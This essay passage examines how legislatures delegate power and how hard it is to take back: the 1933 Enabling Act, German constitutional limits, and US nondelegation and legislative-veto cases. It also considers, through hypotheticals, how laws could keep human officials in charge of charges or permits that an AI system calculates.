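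Ermakoff concludes that politicians who claimed ignorance about Hitler had mostly talked themselves into it after making their choice. Oskar Farny, who had voted for the act, had good reason to claim ignorance when he filled in a denazification questionnaire after the war. He wrote that nobody could have guessed what sort of liar Germany was dealing with. Yet Hitler had told a court in 1930 that his party would use legal means to take over the state. Kaas himself warned in early March 1933 against one party's monopoly of power, and a confidential Centre memo from the time discussed what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy.

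This evidence is convincing about Hitler's aims but less so about his chances of achieving them, since a deputy could know exactly what Hitler wanted and still expect the president, the army or the conservative ministers to stop him.

The Centre's private meetings do not fit the third common explanation, that Catholic conservatives were sympathetic because they had never cared much for parliamentary democracy and found the Nazi programme tolerable. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth spoke against it on the afternoon of the vote. Yet all 72 Centre deputies in the hall, including Brüning, voted yes.

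Ermakoff himself argues that most of the deputies were waiting to see what the others would do. He calls this "alignment" (unrelated to AI alignment), by which he means making oneself indistinguishable from one's colleagues. Morsey's *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) reprints notes by the deputy Clara Siebert. They record Kaas telling the group that nobody could bear the responsibility of an individual vote, so the vote had to be "depersonalized".

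A few people can then change the outcome. Suppose a party has seventy deputies. Five will vote no whatever happens, thirty will vote no if they expect at least ten no votes, and the other thirty-five will vote no if they expect at least thirty. If only the first five speak up, nobody joins them, and the party votes yes by 65 to 5. If five of the thirty also declare themselves early, the rest of the thirty follow, then everyone else does, and the party votes no unanimously, although nobody's opinion of the bill has changed. *Non-action in times of catastrophe* compares this kind of problem to an "assurance game", in which people will act together only if they are confident that enough others will.

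In this example people react to public declarations, a process Ermakoff calls sequential alignment. Deputies can also work out what the group is likely to do by asking colleagues privately, or by guessing how everyone will react to an event they have all seen.

The process does not always help dictators. On the night of 4 August 1789, French nobles hesitated until one duke publicly renounced his feudal privileges, then gave up theirs too. In 1976 Spain's Francoist parliament approved the reform that abolished that parliament.

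Ermakoff's account is better at explaining why a group votes together than which way it votes. The Social Democrats also voted together, but against the act. The Centre's chairman favoured a yes vote and could point to Hitler's promises, while any deputy who opposed it alone faced real danger. Fear and Hitler's assurances therefore still help explain the Centre's vote, though neither acted on each deputy separately. Members of a group can also wait for one another to object without any threat. Company directors who each have doubts about letting an AI system set the budget could all approve it because nobody wants to object first.

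### Consent under threat

The transfer of power may not have been voluntary. The deputies voted in a room full of the Nazis' armed men, and a court would not enforce a contract signed under those conditions. The Communists had no say, and the Reichsrat's members were no longer independent. Refusal might not have saved the republic either. In Ermakoff's model, if the deputies refuse, the challenger can accept defeat or try to seize power illegally, and Hitler had the police and a private army.

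Still, only the deputies could make Hitler's rule lawful. He could probably have ruled by force, but he needed the cooperation of judges and officials, and legality mattered to them. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2016) describes such a vote as closing off any way back to constitutional rule. The Social Democrats refused to vote for the act, which is the best evidence that refusing was possible.

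The Centre Party therefore chose to vote for the act, though under duress. The Reichstag as a whole is hard to call willing, because 107 of its members could not take part. The decemvirs, whom the Romans chose freely, are a clearer example of power given voluntarily. The German case is more useful for showing what happened after the transfer, because the act's written limits would have been just as weak if every deputy had willingly voted for it.

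### What German law built in response

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, still allows parliament to delegate. Under Article 80, a statute may authorise the government, a minister or a state government to issue regulations. But the statute must specify the "content, purpose and scope" of the authority (in the translation hosted by WIPO), and each regulation must state its legal basis. A law allowing a minister to set motorway speed limits to reduce accidents would probably meet these requirements, while one allowing the cabinet to do whatever relieves the nation's distress would not.

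The Federal Constitutional Court developed an additional, stricter rule, mainly in the 1970s. Parliament must decide essential matters itself, above all those that affect basic rights, and may not delegate them even with careful instructions. In 1978 the court applied this rule in a case about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It held that Parliament had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear power, and had done so, but could leave technical safety standards open because knowledge would change.

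In a more recent case, the court ruled against parliament over the Climate Change Act of 2019. The act left the government to set emission budgets after 2030 by regulation, according to the Ecologic Institute, a research organisation. In *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the court announced that the act was partly unconstitutional because it lacked sufficient specifications for the period from 2031.

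The rule's weakness is that "essential" has no precise meaning, so parliament may not learn that it has delegated too much until the court says so. But the test is how much a decision matters to the people affected, so a more capable delegate does not change the result. German law also requires a separate legal basis for official decisions made entirely by machine.

Article 79 makes it harder for parliament to set aside Article 80 the way the Reichstag set aside the Weimar constitution. Most Weimar jurists thought a two-thirds majority could change anything, and a law passed by that majority could depart from the constitution without changing its text. Article 79 now requires an amendment to change the text expressly and to win the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

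These procedural rules would not have stopped the Enabling Act, since its 444 votes were more than two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 seats. Article 79(3) therefore bars any majority from changing certain principles, including human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the states' part in making laws. Froese notes in *Judicial Restraint or Activism?* that the Basic Law also has no general state of emergency that would suspend constitutional norms. A special emergency procedure lets the government pass bills that the Bundestag has rejected, but laws made that way cannot amend or suspend the constitution.

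The fullest account of what Article 79(3) protects comes from a dispute about a much friendlier delegate. The Treaty of Lisbon gave the European Union new powers, and several politicians and citizens argued that Germany was giving away too much. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, the judges describe the unamendable core as a response to both "creeping erosion" and "sudden breakdown" of a democratic order. They then set conditions for transferring power:

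- The transfer must be specific. Parliament may not give the Union a blanket authorisation.
- The Union may not decide the extent of its own powers. (The German cabinet acquired exactly this ability in January 1934.)
- The transfer must in principle be revocable, and neither the Union nor other members may prevent Germany from leaving.
- Parliament must keep enough room to shape the country's life. The court named criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, social policy, and matters such as education and religion.

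Some limits are stricter than others. The Union may harmonise some criminal law for cross-border cases, but the Bundestag must approve each deployment of German troops abroad. The court accepted that European obligations would partly bind parliament's budget decisions, provided that parliament kept overall responsibility.

The court upheld the treaty. It objected only to an accompanying German law, which gave the two chambers too small a part in later changes to the Union's powers. It held up ratification until parliament had fixed that law. Schönberger (2009), in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, complains that the reasoning is "so much at odds" with the outcome. The criticism has force, since a list of protected powers means little if the court approves every real transfer. But the court did require a practical correction, which was that German legislators take part where the treaty allowed changes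 without a new ratification. Grimm, in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, discusses the danger this addresses as a "creeping evisceration" of the state's power to legislate.

No German government since 1949 has tested these rules as Hitler tested the Weimar constitution. They depend on judges who are willing to enforce constitutional limits, and the judges of 1933 were not. The rules would still change the position of everyone else. Officials in 1933 could tell themselves that they were obeying a valid law, but under Article 79(3) a similar act would be void however many deputies voted for it.

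The court accepted that the German people could give up their sovereignty by deciding directly to join a European federal state, even irrevocably, though their representatives have no authority to do this for them. It left open whether the people could also adopt a new constitution that abandoned dignity, freedom and equality.

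## The US nondelegation doctrine

Germany's constitutional court distinguished between what a people may give up and what its representatives may give up on its behalf. American lawyers apply a similar distinction to ordinary statutes. Article I of the US Constitution vests "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not pass these powers on. The usual argument is that the people entrusted them to Congress.

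The Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers, has published a version of this argument based on the private law of agency. If someone gives a specific power to an agent with specific qualities, the agent cannot hand that power to a third party. The retired teacher chose her investment manager for his judgement, so he cannot let his cousin run her account. John Locke argued in 1689 that the people give a legislature power only "to make laws, and not to make legislators".

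But the manager may surely let an assistant place trades under his supervision. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive* (Froomkin, 2024) raises the same difficulty about the Constitution. Article II vests the executive power in the President, and even people who read this strictly accept that his subordinates may use the power if he supervises them. By that reasoning, officials could make rules for Congress as long as Congress could overrule them. The agency argument therefore works better against abdication than against delegation.

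### The intelligible principle

In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), the Supreme Court considered a law that let federal courts make rules for enforcing their own judgments. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Congress could not delegate "powers which are strictly and exclusively legislative", but could let others "fill up the details". He did not define the exact boundary between the two.

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute over the tariff on barium dioxide. Congress had set the rate at four cents a pound but let the President raise or lower it by up to half to equalise production costs between the United States and its competitors. He raised it to six cents. The Court upheld the arrangement because Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow.

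In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan restated the test for the Supreme Court's majority. Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the delegate's authority, so that courts and the public can tell whether the delegate has followed its guidance. Congress must also give more guidance when it delegates more power. An agency needs little guidance to define a "country elevator" (a rural grain store), but much more if its decision will affect the whole economy.

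Congress has failed this test twice, both times in 1935, which the *Texas Law Review* essay *Delegation Running Ratchet* calls the doctrine's "one good year". Both cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, which was central to President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. One section let the President ban shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court objected that Congress had given no policy or criterion for deciding whether to impose the ban.

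Another section let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, which trade groups usually proposed. The Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in New York, appealed after a court convicted them of breaking the Live Poultry Code. The Supreme Court ruled for them unanimously in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, and Justice Benjamin Cardozo called the grant of power "delegation running riot". Congress had set only general aims, such as rehabilitating and expanding industry, and a President could cite those aims to support either higher or lower prices.

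The Recovery Act also lacked a procedure. Dreeben (2026), in *The Hidden Nondelegation Issue Raised by Trump v. Slaughter*, points out that the Court contrasted it with the law that lets the Federal Trade Commission act against "unfair methods of competition". That phrase is hardly more precise than "fair competition", but the commission had several members, had to find facts in particular cases, and was subject to court review. So the Court considered procedure as well as wording when it judged the delegation in 1935.

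| Case | What Congress delegated | Guidance | Constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J.W. Hampton* (1928) | Adjusting tariffs by up to half | Equalise production costs | Yes |
| *Panama Refining* (1935) | Banning certain oil shipments | None | No |
| *Schechter* (1935) | Codes for whole industries | General economic aims | No |
| *National Broadcasting* (1943) | Regulating broadcasters | The "public interest" | Yes |
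| *Mistretta* (1989) | Guidelines for criminal sentences | Stated goals and factors to weigh | Yes |
| *Whitman* (2001) | Air quality standards | What is "requisite to protect the public health" | Yes |
| *Gundy* (2019) | Registering sex offenders convicted before the law | Register them as soon as feasible, on the plurality's reading | Yes |

The Court has upheld some very loosely worded delegations, explaining that it reads the wording in context. "Public interest" gives an agency some guidance when it is allocating a limited number of radio frequencies, because the rest of the statute shows what the licences are for. The same phrase would give almost no guidance in a law that covered every subject.

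In *Mistretta*, Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that no statute can be entirely precise, so any dispute about delegation becomes "a question of degree", which courts are badly placed to settle. He still thought that members of Congress could not "vote all power to the President and adjourn", which is roughly what the French parliament did for Pétain in 1940.

Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a firmer limit on delegation in his *Gundy* dissent. As Dreeben summarises it, Congress could let others fill up details, find the facts that trigger a rule Congress has made, or do things already within their own constitutional powers. Dreeben objects that nobody knows how filling up details differs from making rules under a general standard. It would take many cases to settle the difference, and Congress would have to write laws in the meantime without knowing it.

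### The charge on the phone bill

Gorsuch seemed to have four votes for a stricter doctrine in 2019. The next major test concerned a charge that appears on most American phone bills. Since 1996, telecommunications companies have paid into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates the rate they owe by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenues. If costs are 25% of revenues, a company that expects $100 million in revenue owes $25 million, which it may recover from its customers.

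Congress told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the programmes, without setting a rate or a cap. A non-profit group, Consumers' Research, challenged the 25.2% rate for early 2022 and argued that "sufficient" sets only a minimum. On that reading, the FCC could demand $5 trillion.

The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in June 2025 that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. Kagan's example was that a friend told to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive.

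A ceiling of this kind limits an agency only if Congress has also specified what the money is for. Otherwise, the agency could invent a more expensive programme and collect enough to pay for it. Kagan therefore examined the purposes of the subsidies. Congress had named the beneficiaries and, on her reading, had limited subsidies to services that are affordable, that are essential to education, health or safety, and that a substantial majority of households already buy. The FCC may update the list of services as technology changes, but it must keep applying these criteria.

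Kagan also rejected the argument that only a numerical cap could limit how much the FCC collects. She reasoned that a statute letting it collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy Consumers' Research without constraining the agency in practice.

Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He considered the charge a tax and found no case in which the Court had let an agency tax people domestically without a rate set by Congress, though he allowed that a cap on the total might be enough. The rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without any change in the statute. This was partly because phone revenues had shrunk, but on Gorsuch's figures spending had also nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that spending had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

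Gorsuch's best argument was that the majority had rewritten the law in order to save it. Congress had told the FCC to "consider" the criteria, and the FCC had said for years that a service need not meet every one. He seems right, because it is hard to read "consider" as "require". But the majority's reading also left the FCC, which won the case, with less discretion than it had claimed before. The majority declined to rule on two other provisions, which allow subsidies for "advanced" and "additional" services.

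In their dispute over the hypothetical $5 trillion cap, Kagan wanted a limit that would actually constrain the agency, while Gorsuch wanted Congress to take responsibility. He argued that even a ridiculous cap would let voters know whom to blame for their phone bills, which is why Congress would never pass one.

### Advice and decision

The FCC gets help with the arithmetic from the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit corporation owned by an association of telecommunications companies. Consumers' Research also objected to this second transfer, citing a rule against giving government power to private parties.

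That rule comes from two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the people they were regulating. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a later law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and an agency could approve, reject or change them.

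The phone charge works much like the second coal law:

1. The telecommunications companies forecast their revenues, and the administrator adds up the figures.
2. The administrator estimates what the programmes will cost under the FCC's rules. It may not make policy, and if a rule is unclear it must ask the FCC.
3. It submits the cost estimates at least 60 days before the quarter starts and the revenue figures at least 30 days before.
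4. The FCC reviews the figures, changes them if necessary, and publishes the charge.
5. The FCC has another 14 days to make changes. If it does nothing, the charge takes effect.

The FCC also appoints the administrator's board and approves its budget, and anyone harmed by the administrator's actions can ask the FCC to review the matter afresh. Kagan concluded that the administrator advises the FCC, which makes the decisions.

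Consumers' Research replied that the FCC's approval was a rubber stamp. Kagan answered that how often an agency overrules its adviser is legally irrelevant, as long as the advice cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate could have several explanations. The FCC might be inattentive, or the task might be too narrow to leave much to argue about. The FCC and the administrator might also settle disagreements before anything becomes public, since former commissioners told the Court that the administrator shares its projections informally beforehand.

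This is probably the part of the case that matters most for AI, because so many AI systems formally only recommend. Under Kagan's test, the teacher who approves her system's trades unread is still making every decision. The test requires that she be able to refuse, but not that she use that ability or keep the knowledge she would need to use it well. Fixing this would require knowing whether the reviewer could spot a bad recommendation. Counting rejections would not show that, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also reject very little.

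The administrator mostly did addition and cost estimation under detailed rules, and it had to refer unsettled questions upwards. An AI that makes recommendations may not have these limits. An adviser that resolves such questions itself and reports a single figure has made part of the decision, even if an official signs the result.

The appeals court that first ruled for Consumers' Research thought that the two transfers together hid whether Congress, the FCC or the administrator was responsible for the charge, and that the combination was unconstitutional even if each transfer alone was lawful. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because one rule stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private parties from governing, so an arrangement that satisfies both cannot violate the Constitution by combining them. The ruling settles the legal question, but voters still have trouble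 telling which of the three bodies is responsible for the charge.

### Major questions

Courts can also restrict delegation by reading statutes narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, they require Congress to "speak clearly" when it assigns an agency decisions of vast "economic and political significance", in the Court's words as quoted by the National Constitution Center. Suppose a statute lets an agency regulate the safety of office equipment. The agency could require guards on paper shredders. If it relied on the same statute to ban computers from every office in the country, a court would probably ask for clearer authority.

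The major questions doctrine has recently had more effect than the nondelegation doctrine. According to the *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026), the Court used the major questions doctrine to strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

Gorsuch regards the major questions doctrine as closely related to the nondelegation doctrine, but it protects a legislature only from giving away a great power by accident, not from doing so deliberately. Gorsuch concedes this in his *Consumers' Research* dissent, where he imagines a Congress "weary of the hard business of legislating" that clearly hands its power to a willing executive. Germany's Enabling Act was a clear transfer of this kind.

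Critics doubt that the doctrine makes Congress more responsible even in the ordinary case. Leske (2026), in the *Administrative Law Review*, argues that it neither encourages Congress to legislate nor gives judges a principled way to identify excessive delegations. Dreeben expects power to move to the courts, because when judges rule that an agency lacks authority and a deadlocked Congress does not respond, the judges' view of the policy stands. Dreeben makes the same objection to reviving the nondelegation doctrine. The objection is weaker where a court only stops a new programme, because the law then stays as it was, but the judges have still chosen which programmes to stop.

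### Was there ever such a rule?

Gorsuch describes a stricter doctrine as a return to the founders' Constitution, but historians and lawyers disagree about whether the founders had a nondelegation doctrine. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), argue that they did not. They say the founders thought a legislature could not permanently give away its power but saw nothing wrong with authorising others to make binding rules. Ilan Wurman replied the same year, in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, that early politicians did object to some delegations on constitutional grounds, and that Congress generally settled the important questions itself. Mortenson and Wurman both filed briefs in *Consumers' Research*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*.

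Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined Kagan's opinion, made a shorter version of this argument by listing laws from the first decade of Congress. In 1789 Congress provided pensions for wounded soldiers under whatever regulations the President might make. In 1790 it let three officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important". In 1794 it let the President stop ships from sailing whenever he thought public safety required it.

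Gorsuch answered that the kind of power matters, and that pensions, patents and embargoes did not involve the core legislative task of making rules for private citizens. Kavanaugh's list also included a 1798 law that let federal commissioners revise property tax assessments in whatever way seemed "just and equitable". This example was harder for Gorsuch because it concerned domestic taxation. He pointed out that Congress had capped the total at $2 million and divided it among the states, so the commissioners could change who paid but not how much the government collected.

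These examples show that early Congresses delegated real discretion. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone thought delegation had a limit, because a Congress that stayed within a limit would have left much the same record.

Other sceptics make arguments that don't depend on the founding. In *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that members of Congress may not give away their votes on bills, but that an official who makes rules under a statute is executing it. On their view, even a very broad statute transfers no legislative power. Kavanaugh accepts much of this reasoning but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks a delegate executes the law only if Congress has given it some guidance to follow.

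For *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017), Keith Whittington and Jason Iuliano collected more than two thousand federal and state nondelegation challenges from before 1940. They concluded that the doctrine had never really constrained broad delegations, even when it was supposedly strong. If they are right, strict enforcement today would not restore an earlier practice.

Froomkin believes that the nondelegation doctrine influenced Congress after 1935 even though Congress rarely broke it, because Congress began to spread regulatory power across specialised agencies with set procedures. Case counts cannot settle whether the doctrine had this influence, because they leave out laws that Congress wrote differently to avoid a challenge. The growth of specialised agencies does not prove it either, since Congress may also have wanted them for their expertise.

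*The Shaky Structural Foundations of the New Nondelegation Doctrine*, a critique of Gorsuch, suggests that the difficulty of passing any law may be an adequate safeguard against bad delegations, even without help from the courts. This seems too optimistic about emergencies, when legislatures can act very quickly. Both chambers passed the delegation at issue in the 1935 cases, which was the broadest in American peacetime history.

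### Presidents, agencies and the law in late 2026

Froomkin would keep the existing test but apply it more strictly when Congress delegates directly to the President. A court would first ask who the delegate is. An agency works on a limited subject and has internal divisions of responsibility and procedures that make it collect evidence and give reasons, whereas a President can act on personal will across the whole government. If Congress wanted to give him a broad power, it would have to add tighter limits or procedures, or choose an agency instead.

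The 1935 cases fit this proposal because both concerned powers given to the President. *J.W. Hampton* also fits, because the President could change a tariff only within numerical limits.

Kavanaugh takes nearly the opposite view. He treats a delegation to an executive agency as a delegation to the President, because the President controls the agency, and he is more troubled by agencies that the President does not control. He and Gorsuch also see fewer problems with delegation in foreign affairs, where the President has constitutional powers of his own. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, predicts that this exception will matter in disputes over tariffs, immigration and border policy. If it does, judges who favour a strict doctrine could apply it most leniently in the areas where a President is freest to act alone.

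The Court has since weakened Froomkin's distinction. In June 2026 it struck down most of the limits protecting the independence of regulatory agencies, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. Agencies still have narrower tasks and follow more procedures than a President does, but the President can now dismiss most of the people who run them.

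The intelligible principle remains the test. A week before that ruling, the Court declined to hear a challenge to the Environmental Protection Agency's climate authority, avoiding what *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (Clark, 2026) called a broader fight over limits on the power of Congress. Lower courts may tighten the test instead. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, notes that all three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* stressed that guidance must be proportionate to the power delegated and that courts must read that guidance in context.

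Advocates of a stricter doctrine have not given up. *Congress Can’t Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* (Berry, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Court should stop agencies from creating crimes. *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right* (Farber, 2026) agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects his solution.

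### A charge set by an AI system

Suppose Congress wants satellite operators to pay for tracking orbital debris, with an AI system working out the charge. One version of the law might read: "The system shall charge operators a fair amount to promote the safe and prosperous use of space. The charge takes effect when the system publishes it."

This law would probably fail even Kagan's forgiving test because it does not say what the money is for. A charge of $1,000 per satellite and a charge of $1 million could both be "fair". A court might try to save the law by reading it narrowly, but would have little text to work with. A more capable system could predict costs better, but that would not help because Congress has not said which costs to cover.

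The second sentence creates a separate problem, because no official has to approve the charge. If a private company runs the system, the law looks like the one in *Carter Coal*. If the government runs it, the precedents are less helpful, since the courts assumed that a person or group would make the decision. On Kavanaugh's account, officials who make rules under a statute use executive power under the President's supervision. A system that no official can overrule is hard to fit into that account.

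Now suppose Congress lists twenty tracking stations and tells the transport department to collect exactly enough to run them by charging the same fee for every satellite. The system estimates next year's costs and counts the satellites. If the stations will cost $90 million and there are 15,000 satellites, the fee is $6,000 per satellite. The department publishes the data and may change the result, and the fee does not take effect until an official signs it.

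This version should pass because "enough, and no more" sets a floor and a ceiling, the list of stations shows what the money is for, and an operator can check the division. Gorsuch might accept it too, because he allows agencies more room to set fees than taxes, and a payment that covers a cost the operators create looks like a fee.

It would pass even if the official signed the system's figure unchanged every year. But the estimate could depend on a choice Congress never made, such as whether to budget for a major collision. The law could address this by copying the rule for the phone charge administrator and requiring the system to refer open questions to the department. If allowing for a collision would raise the charge to $8,000, the official would then see both figures and have to choose one.

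## The legislative veto and the difficulty of taking power back

Congress can delegate a power with clear instructions and still dislike how the President uses it. For about fifty years it had an easy remedy. Many statutes contained a legislative veto, which let one or both houses of Congress, or sometimes a single committee, cancel an executive action by a vote that the President could not block. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that these provisions were unconstitutional, but most of the powers that Congress had granted alongside them survived. Since then, Congress has usually needed the President's agreement to take back a delegated power.

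### Hoover's bargain

In 1932 President Herbert Hoover wanted authority to reorganise the federal government, and in exchange he offered to let either house of Congress reject his plans by majority vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), scholars generally treat the resulting law as the first to contain a legislative veto. Congress had created a modest forerunner in 1867, when it stopped payments for furnishing the White House until a joint committee had approved the accounts.

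The bargain suited both sides because Hoover could redesign departments faster than Congress could, and Congress could stop any plan it disliked. But within a year, shortly before he left office, Hoover questioned whether the veto was constitutional. The Lend-Lease Act of 1941 let Franklin Roosevelt supply America's allies in the Second World War and allowed both houses to end his powers by a vote. Roosevelt also privately thought this condition unconstitutional, but he signed the act without objecting in public.

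Some legislative vetoes required a vote of one house of Congress, and others required a vote of both. Under a "one-and-a-half-house" veto, one house could cancel an action if the other did nothing. By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes contained a legislative veto.

Attorney General Caleb Cushing gave the best legal defence of the legislative veto in 1854, before the practice began. He advised that a resolution of one house could not normally bind an executive official unless an earlier law had made the official subject to such resolutions, because the President had consented by approving that law. On this view, Congress had delegated a power with a condition attached, and a President who disliked the condition could have refused the power.

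### INS v. Chadha

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began proceedings to deport him. By law, the Attorney General could suspend the deportation of someone of good character who would otherwise suffer extreme hardship, and an immigration judge found that Chadha qualified. But either house of Congress could overrule a suspension. The House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five other people, without a debate or a recorded vote. The sponsor of the resolution had obscured the fact that it would overturn the Attorney General's decisions.

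According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, when Chadha challenged the veto in court, the INS joined him in arguing that it was unconstitutional, so the House and Senate had to defend it themselves.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) went in Chadha's favour. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution allows Congress to make law in only one way. Both houses must pass a bill (bicameralism), and the President must have the chance to sign or veto it (presentment).
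2. Congress is making law when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress.
3. The House had done this to Chadha, who could have stayed in the country if it had not voted.
4. The House's decision therefore needed the Senate's agreement and presentment to the President, and it had neither.

Two weeks later the Court also rejected a veto that required both houses, because it still bypassed the President.

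Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the ruling left Congress with a "Hobson's choice". It could refuse to delegate and face the hopeless task of writing detailed laws for every circumstance, or delegate and abdicate its lawmaking function. He also found the majority inconsistent, because the Court had long allowed agencies to issue rules that bind millions of people without a vote in either house. If an agency can change people's rights without bicameralism and presentment, it is hard to see why Congress needs both to stop the agency.

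The majority reasoned that Congress's part ends once it passes a law. (In *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 case about budget cuts, the Court said that at this point "its participation ends".) If Congress wants to change what officials do under the law, it must pass another one. This leaves Congress worse off than an ordinary principal. It must ask the President before it takes back a power he is using, whereas the retired teacher can close her account without asking her investment manager.

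White had the better argument about delegation in general, but the facts of Chadha's case show why the majority distrusted the veto. One house of Congress had decided, with almost no procedure, that six named people should be deported. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning, objected that the House had judged individuals as a court does, without the rules that bind a court. If his view had prevailed, Chadha would still have won, and the Court could have left open whether Congress may veto general regulations and uses of emergency powers.

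### Removing the check and keeping the power

When part of a statute is unconstitutional, a court has to decide whether the rest can stand without it, a question lawyers call severability. In *Chadha*, Justice William Rehnquist argued that Congress would not have let the Attorney General suspend deportations without keeping a veto, so if the veto was invalid, the power to suspend was too. On that view, Chadha would have faced deportation whether or not the veto was valid. The majority disagreed and struck down only the veto.

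In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Court again considered whether the rest of a statute survives when its legislative veto is invalid. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it required them to give hiring preference to certain workers who had lost their jobs. The Labor Department could write regulations for the scheme, subject to a legislative veto. The airlines argued that the whole scheme was invalid because the veto was. The Court upheld the scheme because it concluded that Congress would have enacted it without the veto. It did not hold that every statute survives the loss of its veto, but lower courts have generally kept the rest of the statute as well.

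Removing only the veto was reasonable for a hiring preference, where the veto was a minor part of the scheme. It makes less sense for a bargain like Hoover's, because Congress gave up the power only on the condition that it kept a veto, and the President would now hold that power without the condition. Judges do have a practical reason to remove only the veto, since striking down every power that came with one would have voided parts of several hundred statutes at once.

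Congress can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what happens if the check fails. It did this in 1986, when it handed Washington's two federally owned airports to a new authority and let a board of nine members of Congress reject the authority's major decisions. The law provided that if a court ever stopped the board from acting, the authority would lose its power to make the decisions the board was supposed to review. When the Supreme Court ruled against the board in 1991, the authority could not go on making those decisions without supervision, and Congress had to rewrite the arrangement. Similarly, if an agency lets an AI system issue permits subject to an official's veto, the rules can provide that the system stops issuing them whenever no official is able to use the veto.

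Congress has also kept enacting legislative vetoes that no court would enforce. It enacted nearly a thousand between June 1983 and the end of 2013, according to a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, and a spending law for 2026 still requires two committees to approve certain charges. Agencies often have a reason to comply, because an official who ignores the appropriations committee this year must ask it for money next year. This informal veto works because the agency's funding runs out, so it is much weaker against a power that needs little money or that the President can renew without Congress.

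### The votes needed to take a power back

If every member votes, delegating a power takes 218 of the 435 representatives, 51 of the 100 senators and a President willing to sign. Presidents are usually willing to sign a law that gives them more power. A Senate minority can often delay a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate, whether the bill grants a power or repeals one.

If Congress later votes to repeal a law that gave the President a power, he can veto the repeal. Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators. The President can therefore keep the power with the support of either 34 senators or 146 representatives, even if every other member of Congress wants it back.

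The table shows how the rules change the result when the President wants to keep using a power. It assumes that everyone votes.

| Rule | Votes that end the President's use of the power | Votes that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto | 218 representatives or 51 senators | Half or more of both houses |
| Two-house veto | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
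| New law passed over the President's veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| Power lapses unless Congress approves it | None needed | 218 representatives and 51 senators |

*Chadha* moved many powers from the first two rows to the third, and no one had to show that Congress had intended to make them so hard to take back.

This retrieval problem is milder than the one Germany had after 1933. An American President cannot abolish Congress or choose its members, and his term ends. But the problem arises without force or illegality, because the delegate has a formal role in deciding whether to end the delegation.

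### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control the use of emergency powers. A President who declares an emergency gains special powers under many other statutes. The act required the President to declare emergencies formally, and each one would lapse after a year unless he published a notice continuing it. The two houses of Congress could end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. They were also supposed to meet every six months to consider doing so.

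*Chadha* made the concurrent resolution ineffective, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Congress left the rest of the law unchanged, so a law it had written to limit emergency powers now let a President continue an emergency every year by publishing a notice.

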